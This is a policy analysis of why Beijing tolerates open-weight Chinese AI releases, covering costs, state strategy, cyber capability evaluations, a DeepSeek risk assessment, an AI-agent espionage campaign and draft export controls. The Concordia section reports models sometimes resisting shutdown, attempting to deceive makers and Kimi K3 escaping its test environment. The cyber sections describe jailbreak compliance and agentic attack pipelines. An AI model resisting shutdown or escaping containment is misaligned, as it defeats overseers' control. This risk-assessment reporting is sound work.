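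Price is another reason. Access to American models costs up to 30 times as much per token (the small chunk of text by which AI companies charge) as access to Chinese ones, according to a congressional report discussed in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026). That is the widest gap, and it excludes the cost of running a model on one's own servers. By August 2026, Chinese models processed close to 60% of the tokens on OpenRouter, nearly three times their share in January, according to *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI* (Rogin and Frankel).

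A free download brings in no money, so companies hope some users will buy something else. Meinhardt and colleagues explain that Alibaba uses Qwen to attract customers to its cloud business. DeepSeek has no large cloud business and has reportedly installed its models on the premises of Chinese public bodies. By March 2025, at least 72 local government agencies in China had adopted versions of DeepSeek's models. Whether any of this will be profitable in the long run is uncertain.

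Outside developers also do work that the company would otherwise have to pay for. They adapt a model to new languages and trades, and often publish the results, which the company can then study. In September 2025, 63% of new derivative models on Hugging Face were built on Chinese base models. Chinese labs also learn from each other's releases. A May 2026 report in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main theoretical journal, called open source a way to "concentrate collective force", according to the newsletter China Policy.

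But Alibaba learns little from private use of its models. If Airbnb runs Qwen on its own servers, Alibaba doesn't see the conversations or Airbnb's changes to the model. Luong expects larger gains inside China, where cheap open models can spread through factories and robots. The specialised data they produce might then improve later models in ways that American companies could not easily copy.

Open release also helps start-ups attract investors and talent. Webster notes that DeepSeek's fame showed other start-ups how much attention open release could bring them. It doesn't necessarily make customers trust the company. DoorDash told congressional investigators that it treats Chinese models' outputs and proposed actions as untrusted and checks the model files for tampering. Having the weights lets a cautious customer add such checks, so it can use a Chinese model without trusting its developer.

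Last, open release helps Chinese companies cope with a shortage of advanced chips. Answering millions of users takes chips that a company could otherwise use to train its next model. When it publishes the weights, the users or their cloud providers supply the chips. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an Asia Society account of the Shanghai conference by Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, cites practitioners who said Huawei's chips were roughly two generations behind the leading ones. Huawei can partly make up for this in training by linking thousands of chips together, but that does much less to make each answer cheaper.

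According to the same account, companies also have a reason to become less generous with open releases. Chinese customers pay little for text models, so the labs increasingly depend on foreign customers who pay for hosted models. An outside provider that runs K3 from the published weights competes with Moonshot for these customers. K3's licence requires large providers to make a deal with Moonshot, and Alibaba has sought a share of outside providers' revenue from Qwen 3.8.

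### Chinese foundations for Japanese and Singaporean models

In March 2026 the Japanese company Rakuten launched Rakuten AI 3.0, the largest model in Japan, with some funding from the government's national AI programme. The model's configuration files showed that Rakuten had built it on DeepSeek V3. Homeland Security Newswire reports that another developer in the programme, Abeja, used Qwen, as did the makers of Sea-Lion, Singapore's flagship model.

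These cases show how widely Chinese models can spread in wealthy democracies. Engineers who know DeepSeek's design will probably find its next model easy to adopt, and Meinhardt and colleagues suggest that Singapore's choice could bring Alibaba cloud customers from across Southeast Asia. It is less clear what power this adoption gives Beijing. China can't switch off a copy of DeepSeek V3 that Rakuten already has. Because open weights can't be recalled, they are dangerous in the wrong hands but also a poor tool for coercion. Beijing's leverage would come from withholding later versions, and it would be weak if another country offered a similarly good model.

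Customers depend more heavily on China when a Chinese company also supplies the computers that run the model. Huawei, for example, has marketed DeepSeek as part of its cloud service in South Africa, and it could cut off a customer that rented both the model and the computers from it.

Open release can also benefit China without making other countries dependent on it. Lohn argues that free Chinese models undercut the market for American AI services and reduce the leverage the United States would have as the world's supplier. A government that can download Qwen has less reason to accept American terms, even if it never does what China asks.

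### How the state has promoted open source

The 2017 national AI plan presented open source mainly as a way for Chinese companies, universities and government to pool their work. In June 2020, with backing from the industry ministry, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and others founded the OpenAtom Foundation, which supports open-source projects. Much of the early interest in open source was about self-reliance. China Policy cites a 2019 article in *Qiushi* warning that Meta and Google controlled the main software for building AI. It also cites a 2021 article, which the planning ministry reposted, about the danger that sanctions could cut off access to GitHub, the American site where programmers share code.

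The State Council's AI Plus policy of August 2025, which aims to spread AI through the economy, was more ambitious. According to an English summary by GMT8 Press, it supports open-source communities and encourages universities to count open-source work toward students' credits and teachers' achievements. It also calls for open-source projects and tools "with international influence". The policy encourages companies to explore new uses of open source, which is much weaker than telling them to publish their strongest models.

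On 17 July 2026 the planning ministry, the NDRC, and other departments issued an action plan for international cooperation on AI. LexisNexis China's *Action Plan for AI Cooperation and Development Released* (2026) lists the plan's eight initiatives, which include "open-source ecosystem sharing", wider access to computing power and collaboration on AI safety. The NDRC therefore wants to share Chinese AI abroad.

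The day before, 29 countries had signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), headquartered there. The reported founders include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Pakistan, but no major Western democracy. Trivium China's *New Action Plan details China's Global South AI push* (2026) calls the NDRC's plan "unmistakably the new body's to-do list", although the plan doesn't name WAICO. Xi also offered people from developing countries 5,000 AI training places over five years.

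Observers disagree about WAICO's purpose. It could be a rival to the United Nations' work on AI, designed to set standards and make poorer countries dependent before the UN produces anything binding. Or it could help provide the training and computing power that the UN also wants those countries to have. Graylin and colleagues think China intends the first but WAICO will actually do the second. Either way, WAICO can't explain the cases in Japan, since Rakuten launched its model four months before the organisation existed.

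### The House report of November 2026

American politicians have made the strongest claims about a Chinese plan. On 20 November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China published the report that Uren discusses, after a seven-month investigation of American companies' use of Chinese models. The committees found that Chinese companies' open releases are part of "a deliberate PRC strategy to expand global dependence", which the state supports with money and favourable policies, and that Chinese developers have begun to charge for what they once gave away.

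In the foreword, the two committee chairmen compare the models to telecommunications equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which spread through American networks because it was cheap. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen think AI models will be harder to remove, because companies can adapt and rename them without disclosing where they came from. That is a reasonable concern for whoever has to find the models, but it doesn't show that anyone in Beijing designed them to be hard to remove.

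The first evidence cited for Beijing's intent is the State Council's call for an open-source ecosystem with "international influence". The phrase matches the AI Plus policy and shows that Beijing wants foreigners to use Chinese technology. But many governments want this for their own industries, and it doesn't show that Beijing plans to make other countries dependent on that technology.

The chairmen also quote researchers at a Chinese state academy, who wrote of combining "low-cost technology exports" with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". This is much closer to what the committees claim. But the researchers were describing an approach, and they may have seen a strategy in what companies did for their own reasons. The quotation would be stronger evidence if it came from an official instructing a company to publish its weights.

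The chairmen write that leading Chinese developers are bearing heavy losses with help from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing power. This support makes low prices possible and helps keep the companies in business. Beijing might have supported them even if they had kept their models closed, though, because it also wants a strong AI industry at home.

Finally, the chairmen cite new licences that require some large customers to negotiate separate agreements, and reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. These could be signs of a plan to attract users and then charge them, but they could equally mean that Moonshot needs revenue and that some officials want to keep valuable technology at home.

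Much of the investigation concerned Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. According to Uren, all three said they chose models for their performance, cost, speed and flexibility. The House Homeland Security Committee had conceded in July that American companies might have such practical reasons, including wanting to avoid relying on a few closed suppliers. This is good evidence of why American companies use Chinese models, but it shows little about why Chinese developers release them.

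Cursor's plans also raise doubts about how firmly the "ecosystem" locks customers in. Anysphere built its coding model Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, but Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that the company told the committees it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk". Cursor is an unusual customer because SpaceX, which bought it in August, has its own Grok models. But the committees recommend a national programme to develop American open-weight models, which makes sense only if many customers would switch to them.

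### Companies first, government afterwards

Meinhardt and colleagues describe the state as mostly following the companies. DeepSeek rose with little or no direct state support. It released V2 openly in May 2024, but received major political recognition only after V3, released that December, attracted wide attention among AI developers. Premier Li Qiang then invited its founder, Liang Wenfeng, to a government symposium. The state had helped indirectly by educating engineers and paying for research and computing infrastructure, which would also have been useful to a company with closed models.

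Baidu's late move to open weights also suggests that the government didn't order companies to release their models openly. Baidu published the weights of its flagship models only in June 2025, eight years after the national plan endorsed open source. By then, the success of permissively licensed models was putting pressure on other developers to publish theirs.

Alibaba has alternated between open and closed releases. In 2026 it kept the most powerful version of Qwen 3.6 closed, published the weights of its largest Qwen 3.8 model, and then kept the larger Qwen 4 closed. Official encouragement of open source changed much less over the same period, so it does not explain these decisions well. Webster points out that Alibaba, unlike the start-ups, has a huge cloud business, so it has the machines to serve users itself and other services to sell them.

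The heads of Chinese labs told Graylin and colleagues that the government had not pressured them to close their models. They had an obvious reason to say this to foreign visitors, and the government may still have encouraged them to release models openly. But their account fits what Baidu and Alibaba did.

The distinction between company and state has since become less clear. Graylin and colleagues write that DeepSeek is now partly state-owned and that its valuation is based partly on expected state support. Local and central government bodies want shares in start-ups, but some start-ups resist because state ownership could hurt them abroad.

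The committees' phrase "deliberate strategy" is therefore a poor description of how DeepSeek came to publish R1 in January 2025. It fits the policy of July 2026 much better, because by then the government had an action plan and an international organisation for spreading Chinese AI. The government seems to have adopted a strategy that Chinese companies had already shown to work.

### What large benefits imply about concern

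The decision rule implies that a government may permit a release that benefits it greatly, whether or not it is worried about catastrophic risk. The more these benefits explain China's tolerance, the less that tolerance shows about how worried its officials are.

In the earlier example, a release that a concerned government would permit with a probability of only 0.2 lowered the probability of concern from 0.5 to about 0.17. If the benefits are large enough to raise the 0.2 to 0.6, the probability of concern falls only to about 0.39. (The 0.6 is a guess, like the other figures.)

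However, while China would have lost nearly all the benefits of openness if it had banned every open release, officials had milder options. They could have asked Moonshot to wait a month while someone tested whether K3 could help with cyberattacks or pathogens. Rakuten launched its model about fifteen months after DeepSeek first released V3, so a month's delay would hardly have affected that kind of adoption. The strategic reading therefore explains why Beijing hasn't banned open weights, but it is a much weaker explanation of why Beijing didn't require tests.

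Its defenders could reply that delays hurt a company in a fast-moving market. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) reports that K3 beat Fable 5 at coding within a day of K3's launch. Moonshot might have lost the resulting publicity if it had waited and an American company had released something better in the meantime. Tests also use scarce chips and staff, and several people at the conference told Graylin and colleagues that labs short of computing power are more likely to cut corners on safety. But K3's launch had already brought Moonshot this publicity, so delaying only the weights would not have taken it away.

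A desire for influence can also make a government more cautious. Webster suggests that if people blamed a Chinese model for a cyber catastrophe, China's reputation could suffer as it did over Covid. The House chairmen already cite reports that an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October, using a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. If such attacks become common, foreign governments will have a reason other than rivalry to avoid Chinese models. Beijing would then have to care about misuse even if influence were its only goal.

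### Accepting a risk and never considering it

A government that permits K3 for its benefits may or may not have weighed the risks. Its officials might have estimated how much harm the model could add, compared this with the gains and decided to accept it. Or the offices that promote AI might have counted the model's users without anyone considering the risk from pathogens.

Some official language suggests the first kind. Xi has said since 2014 that development is the foundation of security and security the precondition of development, and China's rules on generative AI require equal emphasis on both. Gou Husheng, who chairs a state-owned engineering consultancy, warned in *Qiushi* in September 2025 against both "slamming the brakes" for fear of risk and "flooring the accelerator". Chinese officials are clearly used to talking about balance, but they could repeat these phrases without anyone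 having worked out how much a particular model would help a terrorist.

In Shanghai, Graylin and colleagues heard something closer to the second. Contacts close to the regulators said that "safety" in practice meant security and control of information. Chemical, biological and nuclear misuse received comparatively little attention, and loss of control was largely absent from the labs' priorities, though some safety institutions were taking more interest in it. The advisers China Policy quotes on the risks of open source worried mostly about dependence on American tools. TC260 did write about weapons and open models, but it belongs to a different part of the government from the NDRC, so its warnings may never have influenced the decision to promote open source.

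In private talks reported in July, officials told labs they feared cyberwar and biological weapons. This suggests that at least some people had begun to weigh the risks against the gains before Moonshot published K3. There is no similar evidence for R1, which was released eighteen months earlier.

A foreign government would need to approach the two cases differently. Officials who have accepted a risk may change their minds if they see evidence that it has grown, or if the benefits shrink, but those who never considered it first need someone to put it on their agenda. Graylin and colleagues think Beijing would be more receptive to proposals about stopping criminals and terrorists from using AI than to proposals about loss of control.

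The timing of restrictions could also help distinguish the cases. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026), from the Indian think tank Takshashila Institution, predicts that Beijing will begin to limit openness around late 2028, once the domestic industry has consolidated, foreign users depend on Chinese technology, and cheap models have saturated the market. None of these three thresholds concerns how dangerous the models are. If Beijing cares only about influence and industry, it should wait to restrict releases until the benefits run out, even if the models become dangerous long before then. The Ministry of Commerce published its draft controls in October 2026, about two years before the predicted date.

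## The argument that open release fits a measured view of the risk

On the measured-risk reading, Chinese officials take catastrophic misuse and loss of control seriously, but have judged that the models released so far add too little danger to justify a ban. If this reading is right, they will step in when that changes, whereas a government that cared only about influence and industry would permit open releases for as long as they served those goals.

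Outsiders can partly check this argument because several institutes have tested the models. If the tests suggest that the danger was small, it is easier to believe that officials thought so too, though they may have sincerely held that view and been wrong.

### Who holds this view

Webster gives the fullest version of this argument. He concludes that officials found the risks of publishing recent models such as Kimi K3 acceptable, since the government could have stopped the releases. His view is also partly strategic, because he lists many gains from open release and people accept larger risks for larger gains. It is still a measured view of the risk because he thinks there should be some level of danger at which Beijing would act.

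Mark Witzke, who researches US–China technology policy at the University of California San Diego, expects something similar. He told Shen (2026) of the *South China Morning Post* that open models were approaching the cyber and biological risks of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. China "may make the same calculation as the US", he said, and find such models too dangerous to release, especially openly. He said this on 8 July, before K3's launch and three months before the draft export controls.

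Matt Sheehan interprets Xi's Shanghai speech to mean that the plan for open source could change if the technology does, which is also compatible with this reading. Webster adds that Xi would certainly want to avoid the disasters AI safety researchers fear.

Xi's wording on open source is broad enough that Beijing could withdraw some models and still say that it supports open source. *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*, published in the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *The Strategist*, points out that Chinese state media apply the term to chip designs as well as AI models.

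Cheung and Wang think open weights serve Beijing's own idea of security, which is why security concerns have not changed the policy. When the government, banks and the armed forces hold a model's weights, they can run it offline and train it on classified data, and no supplier can cut them off. This explains why Beijing wants those institutions to have the weights, but a Chinese lab could supply the weights privately instead of publishing them.

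### What might make Beijing act

Webster doubts the common foreign prediction that Beijing will ban open weights once dissidents start using them against the Communist Party. To organise people in China, dissidents have to reach them on Chinese platforms, which verify users' identities and monitor their posts, and a better model does little to help dissidents evade these controls. The labs also train the models to observe some political limits, and running the most capable ones at full capacity can take millions of dollars' worth of hardware. He argues that, with or without AI, the party would be in danger if discontent became widespread enough to overwhelm the state's controls.

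The cost of hardware is the weakest of these points, because a dissident could write leaflets with a much smaller model. But anyone can already download small models, and a ban on new flagship models would not remove them. If Webster is right, a future ban on open weights is more likely to reflect worry about other dangers, so it would be better evidence of concern about catastrophic risk.

Webster thinks cyber threats could well turn China against open release, though perhaps later than outsiders expect. China was already very vulnerable to sabotage and espionage, so a new model changes the kind of attack it faces more than how vulnerable it is. Using a model well also takes skill and computing power. Anthropic had a skilled security team and enormous computing resources when it announced that Mythos had found old flaws in important software. An open release endangers China only if someone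 wants to attack the country, has the skill and machines to use the model, and could not have attacked it with existing tools. Webster isn't sure that such attackers exist.

For biological and chemical weapons, he thinks a proof of concept could move leaders to act, such as a laboratory demonstration that a model can help create a new pathogen. Even then, officials might settle for something milder than a ban.

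Finally, Webster suggests that Chinese officials may believe they would have time to block a Chinese release, or to require a fix that American companies had already tried. Chinese experts have told him that if powerful models turn out to be dangerous in some unexpected way, the Americans will probably find out first. Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations suggested to him that a major incident could lead Beijing to stop the most advanced open releases without necessarily closing every model.

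Waiting to see whether American models prove dangerous is sensible when the dangers appear quickly and in public. But if someone discovers a danger a year after an American launch, people may already have downloaded an equally capable Chinese model. Waiting also gives less warning as the gap between the two countries' models narrows.

### Tests of cyberattack

The US government's testing body, CAISI, published its first evaluation of Chinese models in September 2025. According to 聯合新聞網's *美國政府發布報告 指DeepSeek存在多重缺陷與風險*, the evaluation compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. DeepSeek's best model trailed most in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the best American model solved over 20% more. The gap in safeguards was much larger, with DeepSeek's most secure model complying with 94% of plainly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8%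 for the American reference models.

The US commerce secretary used these findings to argue that relying on foreign AI is dangerous and short-sighted, so CAISI's political superiors had an interest in the result. But a finding that Chinese models are weak at cyberattack also makes them look less dangerous to release, which hardly helps an American official who wants to warn about them.

In November 2025 CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model so far but still behind the leading American ones. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on 285 difficult "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately flawed system to find a hidden piece of text. CAISI estimated that V4 Pro would solve 32% of them, the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 solved 46% and GPT-5.5 solved 71%.

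*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), estimates the gap in months by matching each open model with closed models that performed about as well and comparing their release dates. The 70 short tasks ranged from ones suited to a data analyst with little security training to eight that call for an expert with at least ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. V4 Pro trailed by five months.

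AISI also tested both models on simulated attacks against whole networks, which require a long series of steps. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older, and V4 Pro did worse. Overall, AISI estimated that the leading open models trail by four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

The estimate could be off in either direction. AISI did not tune its set-up for the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. But GLM-5.2 matched models older than Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which made two of the largest jumps in cyber capability AISI has recorded. AISI warned that its results can't predict whether open models will make the same jumps.

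The joint UK AISI and CAISI assessment of Kimi K3 first appeared on 23 July 2026, four days before Moonshot published the weights. One of its two tests, ExploitBench, measures how far a model gets in turning a known flaw into a working attack, using 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take control of the target. K3 achieved this in none of 41 attempts, while the leading American models did so in 20 on average.

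The other test, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. In one of its ten attempts, though, K3 completed the entire attack. Two American models did so in six and seven of ten. (With so few attempts, K3's true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to over 40%.)

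The two institutes concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended business systems by itself if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. A real company would usually be harder to attack, since the simulated network had no defenders and its designers had built in a way through. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the comparison shows what the models can do, not what the public could get from them.

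In one later result, the August version of DeepSeek's V4 Pro roughly matched Anthropic's Fable 5 on CyberGym, a benchmark of reproducing known software flaws. It scored 83.3 against Fable 5's 83.1, according to OhmyNews' *딥시크, AI에이전트 시대의 룰메이커가 될 것인가*. But reproducing a flaw is an early stage of an attack, well short of taking over the machine. In April, V4 had also looked much stronger on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report than on others CAISI added.

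On the whole, these tests support the claim that Chinese open models were clearly behind the best closed models in cyberattack capability at release, but they don't show that the open models were harmless.

### Concordia AI's assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro

There is much less evidence on biology and loss of control. The most relevant test is Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), which covers the August version of the model. DeepSeek commissioned it for a payment that the two agreed in advance and that did not depend on the outcome. Concordia AI designed and ran the tests and interpreted the results, and DeepSeek could not change or veto the findings. These terms remove the most obvious conflicts of interest, although DeepSeek still chose the tester, and Concordia AI may want more such work.

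The assessment covered five areas of risk, including cyberattack, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Techkoll's *Deepseek lät externt bolag testa om flaggskeppet V4 Pro kan undkomma mänsklig* (2026) reports that Concordia rated the model's dangerous capabilities below those of the leading closed and open models in all five. (Techkoll is a Swedish site that publishes AI-written articles checked by an editor, so this is a weak source for an important claim.)

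Metro Libre's *DeepSeek encarga a una consultora externa una evaluación*, citing the *South China Morning Post*, adds that the model had only a "limited capacity" to copy itself or deceive its makers. It was substantially safer than the April version but sometimes resisted attempts to shut it down. Fangcun AI's October tests found similar resistance in a later DeepSeek model, *The Straits Times* reported. Bloomberg reporters Ding and Anderson write that Kimi K3 escaped its test environment at AISI but did not try to break into other organisations' websites.

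These results support the measured-risk reading if V4 Pro's dangerous abilities were below those of other open models, because publishing it would then have added little risk. But *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (Stan, 2026) stresses that people can bypass the safeguards that had improved, which weakens that reading. Low ability is therefore much more reassuring than good behaviour in an open model, and that reassurance lasts only until the next release.

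Concordia's report is dated 25 November, according to *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026). The model it tested had been released about three months earlier, so the report can't have informed any official who allowed the release.

Chinese officials did have earlier sources. *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* describes a platform that Concordia launched with a report on the third quarter of 2025. The platform tracks models from 15 developers, including DeepSeek, for cyber, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks, and Concordia calls it the first in China to focus on catastrophic risks. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, continues a series of assessments covering seven areas, including self-replication and uncontrolled AI research by AI systems. The first edition proposed "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes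 and "yellow lines" as early warnings.

So by the time Moonshot released K3, people in China knew how to assess risk in the way this argument assumes officials did. There is no public evidence that officials used this work to decide on any release. If they judged the risk to be low, they may have relied on careful measurement or on a general impression that Chinese models were behind.

This reading is also weakest on biological risk, where a mistake would be worst. In CAISI's April tests, V4 Pro scored 74% on FrontierScience, a set of difficult questions in physics, chemistry and biology. That put it slightly above Opus 4.6 and only five points below GPT-5.5, although it solved fewer than half as many cyber challenges as GPT-5.5. Answering science questions isn't the same as helping someone grow a virus, but the results show that a model months behind in hacking may not be equally far behind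 in scientific knowledge.

### Why a follower can still add danger

A model that trails the closed frontier can still add danger, because it may be the most dangerous one that anyone can download. American companies have already built stronger models, but they can restrict access to them. Anthropic can refuse a request, close an account, or keep a model like Mythos Preview from the public altogether.

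The added danger depends on what a particular attacker could already use:

added help = what the attacker can do with the new model − what the attacker could do with the best model already within reach.

The simulated network attack gives a rough measure of how much K3 would help an attacker. If the attacker can't get past the American models' safeguards, the best alternative is GLM-5.2, which reached step 11, and K3 goes six steps further. If the attacker could somehow use the best American models without safeguards, they would already reach about step 28, and K3 would add only a lower price and more privacy. K3's help differs between the two cases even though its distance behind the frontier is the same.

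Some attackers misuse closed Western models, and others use open ones such as DeepSeek. NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say* reports findings from TeamT5, a Taiwanese security firm. One hacking group managed to use Anthropic's Claude Code to move around inside a Taiwanese technology company. But Charles Li, TeamT5's chief analyst, said that Western models' guardrails take much more effort to bypass than DeepSeek's, which he described as very low.

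A delay of a few months helps defenders. AISI calls it preparation time, during which people with access to the best closed models can find and fix flaws before attackers get the same abilities without safeguards. A model that arrives later is therefore less dangerous than one that reaches the same level first, provided that defenders use the time. This works much better for software than for biology, because nobody can fix weaknesses in the human immune system in four months.

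Moonshot could reasonably say that if it withheld K3, Z.ai or DeepSeek would soon publish something similar. Beijing can't use that excuse, because it could stop all three companies. Since most of the leading open models are Chinese, Beijing should compare K3 with the best open model from outside China. The added danger is probably larger on that comparison than when K3 is compared with other Chinese models.

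Comparing each model only with the one before it can also hide a large change. GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and K3 reached step 17. If the next two leading open models each gained another six steps, they would reach 23 and then 29, about where the best American models were in July. Each release would look like a modest advance, but together they would raise the share of the attack that a model anyone can download could complete from a third to nearly all. According to 程, DeepSeek's December 2026 release policy requires the company to record a model's cumulative contribution to a risk as well as its marginal one.

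A senior engineer at Z.ai gave Cheung and Wang a different reason to think that publishing weights changes little. The engineer said that most people lack the computing power to run the largest models on a scale that could threaten China, and that the United States, which has the power, already has better models. TeamT5's findings partly support this. By August it had recorded no incidents involving K3, which its researchers thought was too expensive for hackers to run. But the same hackers were using the weaker, cheaper DeepSeek. State-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began delegating routine tasks to AI and using it to develop malicious software, though the researchers could not always tell which model the groups had used.

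### Attacks in at least 14 countries

On 29 October 2026 the American security firm CrowdStrike reported a campaign by Vapor Panda, an espionage group it links to China. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) describes how the group targeted more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries over 11 days from 17 October. The targets included foreign ministries, telecoms companies and American defence and semiconductor firms.

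The group used ARTEX, an open-source program that connects a language model to hacking tools. It ran mostly on DeepSeek and partly on a second commercial model that CrowdStrike could not identify. A main AI agent assigned work to other agents, which planned and carried out the intrusion and tried another route into a network when one failed. A human operator gave instructions in Chinese when a decision was needed.

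CrowdStrike confirmed that the intruders had been active inside nine organisations. According to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026), it also told the news site CyberScoop that about 140 had been compromised, but this includes cases in which it had only moderate confidence. The pace was new, with ARTEX sometimes exceeding 1,500 commands an hour, compared with the 40 a person might manage by typing.

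All this activity was probably cheap. The planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens in a single intrusion. At the prices CAISI listed for V4 Pro in the spring, that would cost between about $20 and $2,400, depending on how much of the text DeepSeek had already processed and stored. Prices have changed since, and the group may have used another DeepSeek model. But the Z.ai engineer's argument about computing power looks much weaker if a hacker can rent enough of it for a few thousand dollars or less.

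The campaign also shows a limit of the cyber tests. K3 looked safe on ExploitBench because it could not turn difficult browser flaws into complete attacks, but Vapor Panda's agents mostly used familiar techniques. At a Greek government body, they read officials' email using authentication keys that the operator had given them from a 2022 file. The victim had probably never replaced the keys. The damage came from cheap, persistent attacks on poorly maintained systems, so a model far behind the frontier can still be very useful to an attacker, and AISI's preparation time is little help to organisations that leave the same keys in place for years.

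There are good reasons not to blame open weights for the whole campaign. ARTEX can also run on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*. It is unclear whether Vapor Panda ran downloaded weights, which DeepSeek could not cut off, or paid for access to a hosted DeepSeek model. Rohit Nambiar of Google's threat intelligence group said there is still no evidence of hacking without human involvement. The attackers chose the targets and supplied some of the stolen keys, which fits Webster's point that a threat depends on the user as well as the model.

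Officials could have known that DeepSeek's models would help spies and thieves and still have thought a catastrophe unlikely, because even a large espionage campaign is not the mass harm that people usually mean by that word. But "little danger" is too generous a description of these models as of October 2026. The premise is defensible if it is narrowed to the claim that they had not yet made mass harm much easier.

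Beijing may also not count all of this as harm. Vapor Panda attacked foreign governments and companies, and if it works for the Chinese state, officials may have welcomed the attacks. That would not explain why they permitted open releases, since a state hacking group could get a Chinese model even if its developer never published it. ARTEX's use against South Korean financial institutions is more relevant, because CrowdStrike thinks the attacker was probably an individual in China with no confirmed link to the state. A government that fears attacks on its own banks has good reason to worry about such attackers.

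### What the reading predicts

Critics can object that the measured-risk reading can be used to excuse any release. Whenever a Chinese company publishes a stronger model, defenders of the reading can say that the danger threshold must be higher still. If they never name a threshold, nothing Beijing does could count as evidence against their reading.

Webster expects officials to curb open releases only when the security risks they can't mitigate outweigh the economic and reputational benefits. This reading loosely predicts that Beijing will begin to limit releases as models approach the level at which they could seriously harm China. He adds that this may happen later than some people would hope, or in a different form.

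Witzke's comparison with Mythos makes the prediction easier to test. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, and its abilities were alarming enough to change the US government's view of the risk. If Chinese open models trail by four to seven months on cyber tasks, they would reach that level between about August and November 2026. They could easily take longer, given AISI's warning about the latest jumps. But GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August, already came close to Mythos Preview on one kind of task. If the Chinese government judges danger roughly as the US government did, it should have been preparing limits by the autumn.

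Some events would count against this reading. Suppose a Chinese company published a model that could complete "The Last Ones" in most attempts and regularly take control of its targets on ExploitBench, as the best American models did in July. If officials had neither required tests nor asked the company to weaken those abilities, it would be hard to argue that they were weighing the danger. The same would be true if they allowed a company to publish a model that credible experts had already shown could help an amateur make a pathogen.

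Restrictions milder than a ban would be consistent with a measured view of the risk. Officials might ask for tests before release, delay releasing the weights while defenders fix their systems, or require developers to remove hacking material from the training data.

The timing of restrictions alone would not prove that concern about catastrophe was the reason for them. Beijing could restrict a model that can break into foreign networks because it is dangerous to share or because it is valuable to keep. Li, of TeamT5, told Ding and Anderson that Beijing increasingly views such capabilities as "strategic assets", which would be a reason to restrict them even if officials had no fear of criminals or terrorists. To support the measured-risk reading, the limits would therefore have to depend on the harm a model can do to people, not merely on how advanced or profitable it is. The draft export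 controls appeared in October 2026, within the predicted period, and their wording offers a way to tell the two motives apart.

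## The draft export controls of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, MOFCOM and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 23 AI technologies, including the weights of the largest Chinese models, to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. If the ministries adopt the draft, Chinese companies will for the first time need a licence to publish such weights, though MOFCOM promises to grant it almost automatically.

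### How the draft came about

Officials had probably begun work on the draft before Reuters reported, in July 2026, on MOFCOM's meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. Work on the revision began in the first half of the year, according to an article by Yuyuan Tantian, a new-media account of the state broadcaster, summarised in etnet's *【ＡＩ】玉淵譚天：DeepSeek及MiniMax已完成開源和海外授權使用* (2026). Officials then asked research institutes, industry bodies and leading companies to assess it. Two lawyers at the Beijing firm Dacheng told Yuyuan Tantian that the published text differed from a draft from a few months earlier. Officials had kept adjusting the technical criteria for AI as the industry changed, and had accepted several of the companies' suggestions. The July meetings were probably part of this consultation.

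Several events in those months could have prompted the work. A response to Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview in April would suggest that Beijing feared dangerous models, while a response to Meta's attempt to buy Manus would suggest that it wanted to keep technology at home. In June the US Commerce Department asked Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its strongest models, according to Boston 25 News' *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*, and Beijing may have wanted a similar power.

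The work also began before Xi Jinping's call on 17 July to encourage open source. MOFCOM continued it after the speech but adopted his language. Its published answers to press questions, which the Chinese technology site IT之家 reprinted, list two aims for the AI controls. One is to encourage open source, openness, cooperation and sharing, which is almost exactly Xi's phrase. The draft therefore shows some influence from both the July meetings and the speech.

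### Bans, licences and registration

Each entry in the catalogue has a number, a name and a set of "control points", which define how much of a technology the entry covers. In the numbering that CSET (2025) translated, J marks a technology that nobody may export and X marks one that needs a licence. Companies can export anything else without a licence but must register the contract.

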